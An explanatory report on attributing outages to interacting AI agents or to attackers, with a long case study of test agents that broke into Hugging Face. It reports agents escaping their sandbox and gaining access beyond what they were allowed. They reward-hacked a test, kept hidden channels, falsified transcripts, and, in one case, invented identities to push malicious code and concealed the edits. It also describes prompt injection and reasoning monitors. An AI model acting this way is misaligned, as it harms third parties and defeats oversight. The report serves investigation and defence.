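# How to tell an outage caused by interacting AI agents from a deliberate attack

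## The question and the possible explanations

A digital outage is a period when a service such as email, card payment or flight booking stops working properly. Engineers usually trace the cause to an ordinary fault inside the company that runs the service. The cause is harder to identify when services fail in several countries at once and commercial AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction, were active in all of them. An investigator then has to decide whether an adversary caused the outage or the agents did, by reacting to one another in ways nobody planned. A government that believes it was an attack will look for the attacker and may retaliate, while one that believes it was an accident will press companies to change how they run their software. A wrong conclusion can lead a government to accuse a state that did nothing, or leave an attacker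 free to strike again.

The United States faced this question in November 2026, when many people online blamed AI agents for a series of outages. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, reported disruptions on four consecutive weekdays, including a nationwide halt to air travel, a Microsoft outage that hit email and a brief disruption of the National Security Agency's network. Experts told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that they saw no link to hacking. Companies and officials attributed most of the failures to software patches.

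### Agents and the records they leave

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which together run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts through a tool such as a browser or an email account, observes the result, and repeats these steps. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent platform is the company or service that runs the agent, and it may be neither the principal nor the maker of the model. The platform holds the first copy of the trace, which is the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results.

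Suppose a builder and an architect at different firms share a project calendar, and each has an assistant agent from a different platform. The builder wants site meetings in the morning, but the architect wants mornings free for drawing. The builder's agent keeps moving Thursday's meeting to nine, and the architect's agent keeps moving it back to three. Every move sends a notice to forty subcontractors, some of whom have their own agents that reply, propose another time or rebook a van. By lunchtime the calendar service has received so many requests that it suspends the account, and the project loses its schedule. Each agent did what its user had asked. The trace from either agent shows that the meeting kept moving, but an investigator has to compare both to see why.

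Reid and colleagues expect agents inside organisations today to encounter one another in shared calendars, documents and codebases. The companies they consulted up to mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design, though consumers' agents were starting to use company services as customers. The idea of a failure spreading between the agents of many firms in many countries is therefore an extrapolation from small cases, and an investigator should be slow to assume that one has happened.

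### Four explanations and their mixtures

An ordinary fault is a failure caused by a bug, a bad update, overload or broken equipment, with no contribution from agents. The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 is a well-described example. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden Windows defect in a configuration that the company's email service used. Three conditions combined to trigger the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the defect, that combination would have been within normal limits. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic, and by Walker's account the load overwhelmed machines that were still recovering. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer Walker interviewed, compares such cascades to a junction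 where the traffic light fails and queues spill into the surrounding streets. Because this cascade occurred without agents, a runaway reaction between software systems is not by itself a sign that agents were involved.

Emergent agent failure is harm that several agents cause by interacting and that no person or organisation intended. The calendar quarrel is a small example. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), an agent incident can exist purely at run time, arising from the way components interact, so an engineer who inspected each agent beforehand might find nothing to fix. The paper treats it as an open question when such an incident belongs in a traditional security report and when it needs a report designed for agents.

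A hijacked agent legitimately works for one party but is steered by an outsider. The outsider usually does this through prompt injection, in which the agent acts on instructions that the outsider has placed in material it will read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot in which security testers put instructions into an email and got the agent to give up sensitive information without its user's knowledge. In the calendar example, the instructions might be hidden in the notes of a meeting invitation.

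An ordered attack is harm that a person, group or state intended and started, with or without agents. It overlaps with hijacking, since an outsider who hijacks agents to bring down a service has also ordered an attack. The distinction is still useful because hijacking leaves distinctive evidence in what the agents read, and because the hijacker may have wanted something much smaller than the outage that followed, such as the contents of one mailbox.

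An outage can also have more than one of these explanations. An adversary who knows that a population of agents is fragile may publish a false notice that thousands of purchasing agents will act on at once. The agents then do nearly all the damage while working as designed. Alternatively, an ordinary fault may degrade a service, which then collapses because agents keep retrying failed requests. Only the first case involves intent to harm, although the later part of the record could look much the same in both. A finding that names only "the agents" as the cause would not distinguish between them.

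The wave of patching in November 2026 came as AI models were finding software flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the banking outages and to the one at the National Security Agency. An outage caused by a bad patch is still an ordinary fault if a person chose and installed the patch, even if AI found the flaw it was meant to fix. Otherwise, almost any outage at a firm that uses AI would count as an agent failure. An outage becomes an agent failure when an agent made the change or acted on the systems that failed.

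### Deliberate action and malicious objective

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives engineers who study breakdowns and engineers who study attacks a shared vocabulary for such distinctions. A failure is the event in which a service stops working correctly, and the outage is the period that follows. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error behind the failure, so naming a cause takes judgement.

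The paper's taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, two of which matter most here. One is the objective. A fault is malicious if someone introduced it to cause harm, and the taxonomy then makes no further distinction about intent. For faults that aren't malicious, the other criterion is whether the action itself was intended. A technician who mistypes a setting has made a mistake, which the taxonomy calls nondeliberate. If the technician instead switches off a safety check to finish sooner, that is a bad decision, and the fault is deliberate but not malicious. The paper's own example is an operator who knowingly violates a procedure without realising what damage may follow. Proof that someone intended an action is therefore not proof that they intended harm, though it is easy to assume so when the action is a break-in.

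This scheme is hard to apply to agents because it judges a fault by the objective of the humans who build or use the system. An agent working on a task can encounter a locked system, find a flaw in it and use the flaw to get in. It can do so knowingly, in the limited sense that its trace shows that the system was off limits and its later actions took account of that. Avižienis and colleagues class the use of an exploit, a script that turns a flaw into access, as a malicious fault. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, during what OpenAI describes as internal cybersecurity testing, and no one had ordered the break-in.

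There are two ways to make the old categories fit. The first treats the agent as a tool and blames whoever gave it too much access or too little supervision. The taxonomy allows this because it counts omissions as human-made faults. This reading helps to decide who should answer for the event but describes it badly, because the person made one earlier mistake, while the break-in took a long series of well-chosen steps. The second treats the agent like an operator who deliberately breaks a rule to get the job done, without malice. This description seems closer, although it stretches a category that the paper made for people.

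In this report, "intent" means the intent of a person or an organisation. Reid and colleagues similarly use words such as "plan" and "collude" to describe patterns in agents' behaviour, without implying human-like understanding or intent. This definition is also practical, because a government can accuse, sanction or prosecute people and organisations, whereas an agent may exist only for the length of a task and is not deterred by the threat of dismissal or liability.

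There is a serious objection to the convention. To the company whose servers an agent has entered, the agent behaves as an intruder, choosing targets and working around defences. Putting this in the same category as a mistyped setting hides what the defenders had to deal with. Avižienis and colleagues themselves list "other systems" as well as humans among malicious intruders, with malicious software as an example. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) go further in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for collecting evidence about groups of agents, and plan for agents that anticipate an investigation and produce misleading explanations of their own conduct. An investigator who had ruled out purpose in agents might take such explanations at face value. A careless company could also use the convention as an excuse, pleading that no human had wanted the harm.

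These points are good reasons to record the agents' conduct in full, including whether they got round a barrier or concealed what they did. They do not show that a person or state attacked anyone, which is what a government needs to know before it responds. Investigators should ask whether agents, as well as people, acted deliberately, but should ask only whether people or organisations had a malicious objective. Ezell and colleagues mention a case that is harder to classify, in which an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the machine was unusable. The agent did not interact with other agents, and no outsider steered it. The case is closest to emergent agent failure because nobody intended the outcome, but investigators should state in their finding that one agent acted alone.

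### What happened, what caused it and who is answerable

Sardianos and colleagues criticize current practice for conflating three questions: what happened, what caused it, and who is accountable. Each question has its own standard of evidence, and in their view courts and regulators require an answer only to the last.

To establish what happened, investigators put events in order using records from services, networks and agents. They also check whether the faults were part of a single event, because a cluster of unrelated faults can feel like a coordinated campaign to the people affected. Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints, received nearly six million problem reports in the United States in the seven days to 16 November 2026, the highest weekly total in a year. Over the preceding 30 days, however, Walker's figures show three major outages, when five would be typical.

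To establish a cause, the investigator has to show that the harm would not have occurred, or not in the same way, without a given action or combination of actions. The order of events alone does not show this. When many agents are involved, there may be no single action that meets this test. Reid and colleagues observe that a system can produce behaviour that no agent shows in isolation, in which case there is no single point of failure to locate.

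Who is answerable for an outage depends on different material, such as contracts, permissions, instructions and the care that a competent operator would have taken. Forlini's account of the November patches shows how little knowing the cause can help to settle this. Even where a botched patch explains an outage, it remains unclear whether the engineer approved it without proper checks, the AI tool overstated the danger, or managers had pushed the whole team too hard. Avižienis and colleagues expected a similar difficulty with faults caused by incompetence, which they thought a board of inquiry or a court would probably have to judge. With agents, investigators also have to find out whose they were. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that several parties hold the evidence connecting an agent's outward behaviour to its operator. The victim sees the traffic while the platform holds the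 trace, and neither may know that the other's evidence exists.

### Why the absence of an adversary is hard to show

A single piece of good evidence, such as an order to attack or injected instructions with proof of who wrote them, can establish that there was an adversary, but no single piece of evidence can establish that there wasn't one. An investigator who finds no adversary has searched only certain machines and certain agents' inputs over a certain period. The strength of that result depends on how likely the search was to find evidence of an adversary if it existed.

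Agents make the search harder because an adversary can contribute so little to the harm. Somebody who knew the standing instructions of the two calendar agents could have started their conflict by moving the meeting once. Everything after that would be genuine behaviour by legitimate agents, and the record would differ from that of an accident by one ordinary-looking entry, which might also be missing. Sardianos and colleagues note that a tamper-evident log, in which later changes can be detected, proves that its entries are intact but not that they are complete. When their method finds no cause, they want the result to include how far the search went, and to be read as "never exoneration".

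Investigators can make a stronger case that there was no adversary by showing that another cause was sufficient by itself. Microsoft could point to a specific defect and three conditions, each with an innocent origin. That explanation still rests largely on the company's own account, but it leaves little that would require an attacker to explain. When a failure emerges from interacting agents, there is seldom a specific defect to find. The investigator has to show that the agents' normal behaviour, in that combination, was enough to cause the outage, and then explain what triggered it.

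*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the three officials who addressed Congress on 18 November 2026, each of whom described the possibility of an attack differently. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out an orchestrated attack by a foreign actor, which leaves open the possibility of a domestic one. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was "98 percent confident" that the country's adversaries had not hacked its systems. Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said more broadly that there was no indication of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents, which describes only what the bureau had found by then. Raia added that the work would continue until they were "120 percent sure", but failing to find an attacker cannot prove with certainty that there was none.

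## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an apparent attack that no one had ordered

The officials who investigated the November outages looked for an attacker and reported none. In July, by contrast, Hugging Face found an intruder using stolen credentials and hostile code, and had good reason to suspect that someone had sent it. The intruder was a group of several hundred AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing for hacking skill on its own computers. The agents escaped through flaws in the software around the test and looked for anything that would help them pass. Nobody had told them to access Hugging Face. For four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

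### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system picked up several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes what its staff then found. The intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on the machine processing it. From that machine, the intruder collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend it moved into several internal server clusters. It sent commands to the machines it had taken over through channels on public websites, and these channels moved from place to place automatically. A security team would normally suspect criminals or spies after finding such activity. Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

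The company could tell that agents had carried out the intrusion. Its log held more than 17,000 events spread across many short-lived computing environments, and the software directing the agents looked like a security research tool. It did not know which model the agents ran on or whose they were. It considered two possibilities, both of which assumed a hostile person: a commercial model whose safety limits someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model that had no limits. The company did not consider the true explanation, that a developer had switched off some of its own model's safeguards for a test. The omission is understandable, because the security industry had been predicting attackers with agents for some time and the evidence fit.

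The belief that this was an attack also spread to other countries. On 21 July, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), still described a cyberattack by "attackers". OpenAI publicly named its own models as the source that same day.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker writing it. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. The company estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

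A second report followed on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. By then, Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. It could do so in such detail because, while shutting the intruder out, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer they had been using, which was rented by someone else. Its staff matched those logs to the records of its own platform. A victim would ordinarily have only its own records, which show what reached its servers but not what the agents were trying to do.

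Hugging Face inferred from this material that the agents wanted to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI had set them. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. Such a narrow choice makes theft for profit less likely. But the agents had also copied private source code and a large number of passwords, which a spy would have wanted too. Hugging Face also drew its inference after OpenAI had come forward, so it is hard to say how much an investigator who didn't already know of OpenAI's role would have concluded from the five datasets.

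### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in, according to its own technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services on a set of machines will accept a connection. Staff traced the sweep to agents taking the ExploitGym test. These agents were using an internal store of software packages to leave one another messages and to reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

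Late on 4 July the package store stopped working under sustained heavy use by the agents. Staff who investigated the next day found that agents had given themselves administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents, started a rebuilt version on 6 July and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that the agents were exchanging messages, or what this meant.

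That failure in early July was the only outage in this story, and agents caused it without anyone intending it. OpenAI attributes it only to the volume of agent activity, which leaves open whether the agents were prompting one another to make more requests, as in the calendar quarrel, or whether many of them were just busy at once. The second would be closer to plain overload. The outage lasted little more than a day and affected one service inside one company.

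On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI was running the agents, but it thought it might be one of the victims.

Two days later, staff received another alert, about unusual requests to the system that controls permissions on OpenAI's research network. They traced these to ExploitGym as well, and this time they began shutting the test down. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the activity behind the alert came later than the break-in there, was directed at OpenAI's own machines, and played no part in the break-in. Without that activity, the company might have gone some time without investigating, even though the earlier records were available. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks its models'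 written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How the two investigations met

While following up the alert, OpenAI's staff found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage company, which the report calls Organization 1. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account.

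The three matches differ in strength. Two unconnected intruders can hold the same credential, especially if it has leaked publicly, and the agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI took this match to mean only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The outside account is better evidence, but the agents had got into it with a password posted on a public website, and somebody else could have done the same. The network name belonged to a system that OpenAI ran for its own research. A separate intruder might account for any one of these matches, but all three together would be a remarkable coincidence.

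The matches establish where the activity came from, but they do not rule out that a person was directing it. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI and was working from its machines, or an OpenAI employee acting alone, would have left the same network name at Hugging Face, used the same storage account and held the same credentials. Investigators could exclude these possibilities only by using the traces to learn what the agents had been told to do and how they had chosen their target.

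### What the agents' traces showed

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their study is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

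They worked from a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 traces, which they call transcripts. Each transcript contains one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about one in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale to the public.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face could not count them from outside, and on 27 July it was still writing about "the agent" in the singular.

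The strongest evidence that no person ordered the intrusion comes from the agents' original instructions. As far as Wijk and colleagues could determine, all or nearly all the agents involved had received an ExploitGym task that told them to use a particular flaw in a particular program. Many of the tasks could not be done that way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Most of those on the board came to believe, wrongly, that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

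Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answer. All three investigations had access to logs from the agents, and none found a person who wanted Hugging Face harmed.

The agents gave each other orders of a kind. One agent, a successor to the one that had started the message board, handed out hundreds of assignments there, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. A different agent became an important coordinator of the intrusion itself. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, telling others to wait and vetoing a plan. Someone who intercepted these messages would have seen a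 real chain of command and inferred that a human was at the top of it, but the top was another agent trying to pass a test. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the intrusion began, over 90 percent soon joined in, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task.

An outsider might still have posed as an agent and posted instructions on the board. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to test for this, but they took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the result, they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, so an outsider is unlikely to have posted there regularly.

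The authors are frank about the limits of their work:

- OpenAI fixed the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data. It could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the authors say that, except where they note it, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
- Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them.
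- Some messages passed through other channels, which the copy of the board did not capture.
- The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the authors relied on AI agents to analyse them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the authors could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading.

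These gaps barely weaken the general account, which rests on hundreds of transcripts and thousands of messages that largely agree. They matter more for whether anyone prompted the agents from outside, because one message to one agent could have been enough, and it could be in the missing few percent. But nobody has published evidence of such a message, and the impossible tasks and the message board are enough to explain what happened.

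### How Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute found similar incidents

OpenAI's announcement led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says that staff started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 past test runs, and within a day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

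Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. One incident also affected outsiders at random. A model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. If one of those systems had failed that day, its owner would have found malicious software from an unknown author and nothing connecting it to a test at an AI company.

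The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running its own hacking tests and had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its machines on 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

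In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. To the maintainer, this looked like the work of a patient human fraudster who had accomplices and hid the evidence. Only the institute's records showed that an agent had invented all these people to finish an exercise.

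The three incidents were discovered in very different ways. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which OpenAI linked to its own agents a week after the intrusion ended. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and the institute noticed suspicious traffic leaving its own network. Chance played a large part in the timing, since Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all kept transcripts, so they could reconstruct events once they looked. Much of this account relies on what each organisation chose to disclose about itself. Anthropic and the institute both said they intended to have METR review their incidents.

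### How far the case resembles a cross-border outage

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents read and copied data they should not have, and the clean-up was expensive. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. But its service did not collapse, and no failure spread to companies in other countries.

The agents were also unlike those that businesses use. They belonged to one company, were taking the same test with some safeguards switched off, and could find one another because they shared a package store. Agents that work for different firms have different tasks and share fewer systems. In tests OpenAI ran afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they worked with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That is the company's own figure, from the same kind of hacking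 test, and it may not apply to agents doing other work. The case is good evidence that agents can jointly produce something that looks like an ordered attack, but much weaker evidence of how often commercial agents would do so.

The case also put little strain on relations between countries. OpenAI had a reason to contact Hugging Face, got an answer, and admitted its part publicly the next day. Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the same events would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The network name in Hugging Face's records would then have pointed to a foreign firm. That firm could have truthfully explained that its agents were trying to cheat on a test, but few governments would have believed it without seeing the transcripts.

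Schneier also compares the intrusion to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled computers across the early internet in 1988. The worm is closer to an outage caused by interacting AI agents because it was an experiment that caused widespread failures, but a graduate student wrote and released it, and it involved no agents.

No case made public by early December 2026 seems to fit better. The November outages are the obvious candidates, and Mullin, the homeland security secretary, briefly appeared to treat them as one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that he told Fox News he believed "the SI", meaning superintelligence, was behind them. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quotes the more ordinary explanation Mullin was giving reporters by 17 November, that organisations were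 putting new technology on top of very old computer systems that could not cope.

The organisations' own explanations support this. Walker reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug for its delayed transactions, and that the Federal Aviation Administration said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Agents could produce such a flood, but nothing in Walker's account suggests that they did. Tribune Chronicle's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes the Microsoft failure as disrupting businesses worldwide, but its causes were the defect and the shortage of capacity that Microsoft identified. The newspaper's list of that month's troubles also includes a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, so an investigator who had explained all the other failures on the list as accidents would have been wrong to assume the same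 of that one.

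## Saving the evidence and checking for ordinary faults

Investigators have to explain each failure from the records it left, and some of those records disappear within minutes. They therefore spend the first hours saving evidence, before anyone knows whether the cause was an attack, a runaway interaction between agents or a bad update. Over the following days, they align the timestamps in different firms' records and look for ordinary faults.

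### What to save first

Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise investigators to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. On a single computer, that means copying the memory before the temporary files, and the temporary files before the disks. They also warn against shutting a machine down before the collection is finished. The guide is much older than AI agents, but its rule suggests a workable order for them:

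1. Running sandboxes. A sandbox is the isolated computing environment in which an agent runs code. Platforms often delete it when the task ends, along with any files and programs the agent left there, so the platform should pause it and copy it.
2. Model context, meaning the text that the model is working from at a given moment. When this text grows too long, the agent's software usually drops or summarises the older parts. The message that set an agent off may be gone while the agent is still acting on it.
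3. Message queues, through which services pass work to one another. A queue typically deletes a message once the recipient has dealt with it. A copy of the queue also preserves requests that no agent has yet acted on.
4. Network flow records, which list the machines that contacted each other, when they did so and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. They take up so much space that many companies keep them for only days or weeks.
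5. Traces and records of software changes. These tend to last longer, but most companies delete old ones on a schedule.

Much of this material belongs to agent platforms, which may not know that an outage elsewhere concerns them. Investigators should send each platform a preservation request, which is a request to stop deleting specified records. The platform does not have to hand anything over at this stage, so it can agree before the lawyers have settled who may see what. The request should list the network addresses and times that the victim recorded and cover a period starting well before the outage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's first warning came on 27 June, 12 days before the break-in began.

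Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in, so it could not have known which company to contact. An investigator in that position has to ask every platform that could plausibly be involved to search its own records. These searches can succeed long after an incident if the records still exist. In late July, Anthropic found an incident from April because it had kept the transcripts.

The platforms must also freeze the versions of the models involved, which means keeping a usable copy of each model together with its instructions, settings and tool descriptions. They can still serve a newer version to customers in the meantime. A platform may replace a model, or change the standing instructions its agents receive, without its customers noticing. Investigators who later test the new version will learn little about what the old one would have done. Where one company made the model and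 another runs the agents, both need to receive the request.

### Quick recovery destroys evidence

Restarting a failed server is often the fastest way to bring it back, but it erases the server's memory. Many cloud systems automatically delete any machine that stops responding and start a new one. An investigator may therefore need to have this automatic replacement switched off before doing anything else. NIST, the US standards institute, recognises the conflict between keeping a service running and preserving evidence. Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) lists both among the criteria for choosing how to contain an incident.

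When lives depend on the service, as with a hospital or air traffic control, restoring it comes first, even if the investigator loses evidence. In other cases, staff can disconnect a few of the failed machines, keep them unchanged and rebuild the rest from clean copies. OpenAI did something similar with its overloaded package store, but the rebuilt version didn't start until the next day, and a bank could rarely wait that long.

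Saving a sample of the sandboxes works well for finding a defect that every machine shares, but badly for finding a hidden instruction that reached only one agent. If investigators save 50 sandboxes out of 5,000, they have a one in a hundred chance of saving that agent's sandbox. It makes sense to keep every trace, because text takes little space, and to sample only the bulky copies of whole machines.

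Pausing an agent preserves more evidence than deleting it, but changes what the other agents do. If the platform pauses the architect's agent in the calendar quarrel, the builder's agent wins and the moves stop, though the subcontractors' agents may go on rebooking vans. Staff should write down the time of everything they do during the recovery. Otherwise, someone reading the records a month later may mistake a manual restart for an agent's action.

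### Putting the records on one clock

Each firm timestamps its records with its own computers' clocks, and those clocks can disagree. Suppose a buyer's agent at Firm A cancels an order, and 200 milliseconds later a seller's agent at Firm B reacts by cutting its price. If Firm A's clock is right but Firm B's is three seconds slow, the records will show the price cut 2.8 seconds before the cancellation.

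| Event | True time | Time in the firm's log |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent cancels the order | 12:00:00.000 | 12:00:00.000 |
| B's agent receives the cancellation | 12:00:00.050 | 11:59:57.050 |
| B's agent cuts the price | 12:00:00.200 | 11:59:57.200 |
| A's agent receives the new price | 12:00:00.260 | 12:00:00.260 |

The cancellation caused the price cut, but if investigators merge the two logs and sort them by time, the cut will appear 2.8 seconds before the cancellation. The buyer will then seem to have cancelled to buy again at the lower price. Over thousands of such exchanges, investigators could blame the wrong firm's agents for starting a collapse.

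Investigators can use the message timestamps to correct for the difference between the clocks, because no message can arrive before it is sent. A sent the cancellation at 12:00:00.000 and B logged its arrival at 11:59:57.050, so B's clock is at least 2.95 seconds behind A's. B logged sending the price cut at 11:59:57.200 and A received it at 12:00:00.260, so B's clock is at most 3.06 seconds behind. Adding 2.95 to 3.06 seconds to B's timestamps restores the true order, with the price cut sent 0.15 to 0.26 seconds after the cancellation.

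The remaining uncertainty of 0.11 seconds is the total time the two messages spent in transit. If two events at different firms are closer together than that, and no message links them, their order stays unknown. Clocks also drift, so investigators need to repeat the calculation for different parts of the incident. If no single correction fits all the messages in a short period, a clock may have jumped or someone may have altered a log, and investigators should find out which.

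A log entry's timestamp can be wrong even when the server's clock is correct. Some systems timestamp an entry when they write it, which on an overloaded server may be well after the event. Such errors are most likely during the outage, when the order of events matters most.

Investigators had to solve the same problem after the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments set up a joint task force, whose *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) counts more than 800 events, such as lines and generators disconnecting, most of them between 4:06 and 4:12 in the afternoon. Companies had time-stamped their records in different ways, and not all of them had set their clocks to the national standard, so checking the times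 was a large and sometimes difficult job. The electricity industry later adopted rules on synchronised recorders. The task force published a timeline within a month but said it was not meant to show which events had caused which.

### Why ordinary faults come first

Ordinary faults cause most outages, and the records needed to confirm one are usually easy to get. Staff can also check within hours for the specific effects a suspected fault would have, whereas a search for a hidden adversary may take months without a conclusive result. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that a failure at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in January 2023 halted flights nationwide and raised fears of a cyberattack. The agency later found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

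The checks use four kinds of record. Change records list what staff altered in the hours before the failure and who approved it. Update times show whether each machine's problems began after it was updated, and whether machines without the update kept working normally. Capacity data show whether the load exceeded the system's limits before it failed or only afterwards, when users and programs were retrying. A vendor's bulletins may show that customers elsewhere have the same problem, which can explain why services in several countries failed together without anyone coordinating it.

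A match does not establish the cause, because an intruder with a stolen password or an agent can make a change that looks routine. Staff should find out who or what made the change, then reverse it to see whether the service recovers. Recovery alone does not prove that the change caused the outage, since the restart that accompanies a reversal may have fixed the problem. Reproducing the failure on a test system is better evidence.

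Testing ordinary faults first should not delay the search for an attacker, because evidence of an attack is also lost over time. The 2003 task force had engineers study the grid while a separate security group looked for malicious causes. The security group used intelligence and police reports, interviewed power company staff, and reconstructed how the control-room computers had failed. It examined accidental computer failures as well as hostile ones.

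The security group found no evidence that malicious actors had caused or contributed to the blackout, although several things had made an attack seem likely. An internet worm was spreading that week, and al-Qaeda had reportedly claimed responsibility. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had also stopped working without warning, so its operators did not realise that lines were failing, as an attacker would have wanted. The group judged the al-Qaeda claims inconsistent with its findings and found no sign that worms had significantly affected the power systems.

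That result was more convincing because the engineers had meanwhile shown an adequate explanation for the blackout. It began when power lines touched overgrown trees, while FirstEnergy's operators had no working alarms and did too little to relieve the strain on the grid.

### How Cloudflare mistook a faulty file for an attack

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made the opposite mistake at first. When its network began to fail on 18 November 2025, staff suspected a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service with traffic until it cannot respond. The company's chief executive explains why in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

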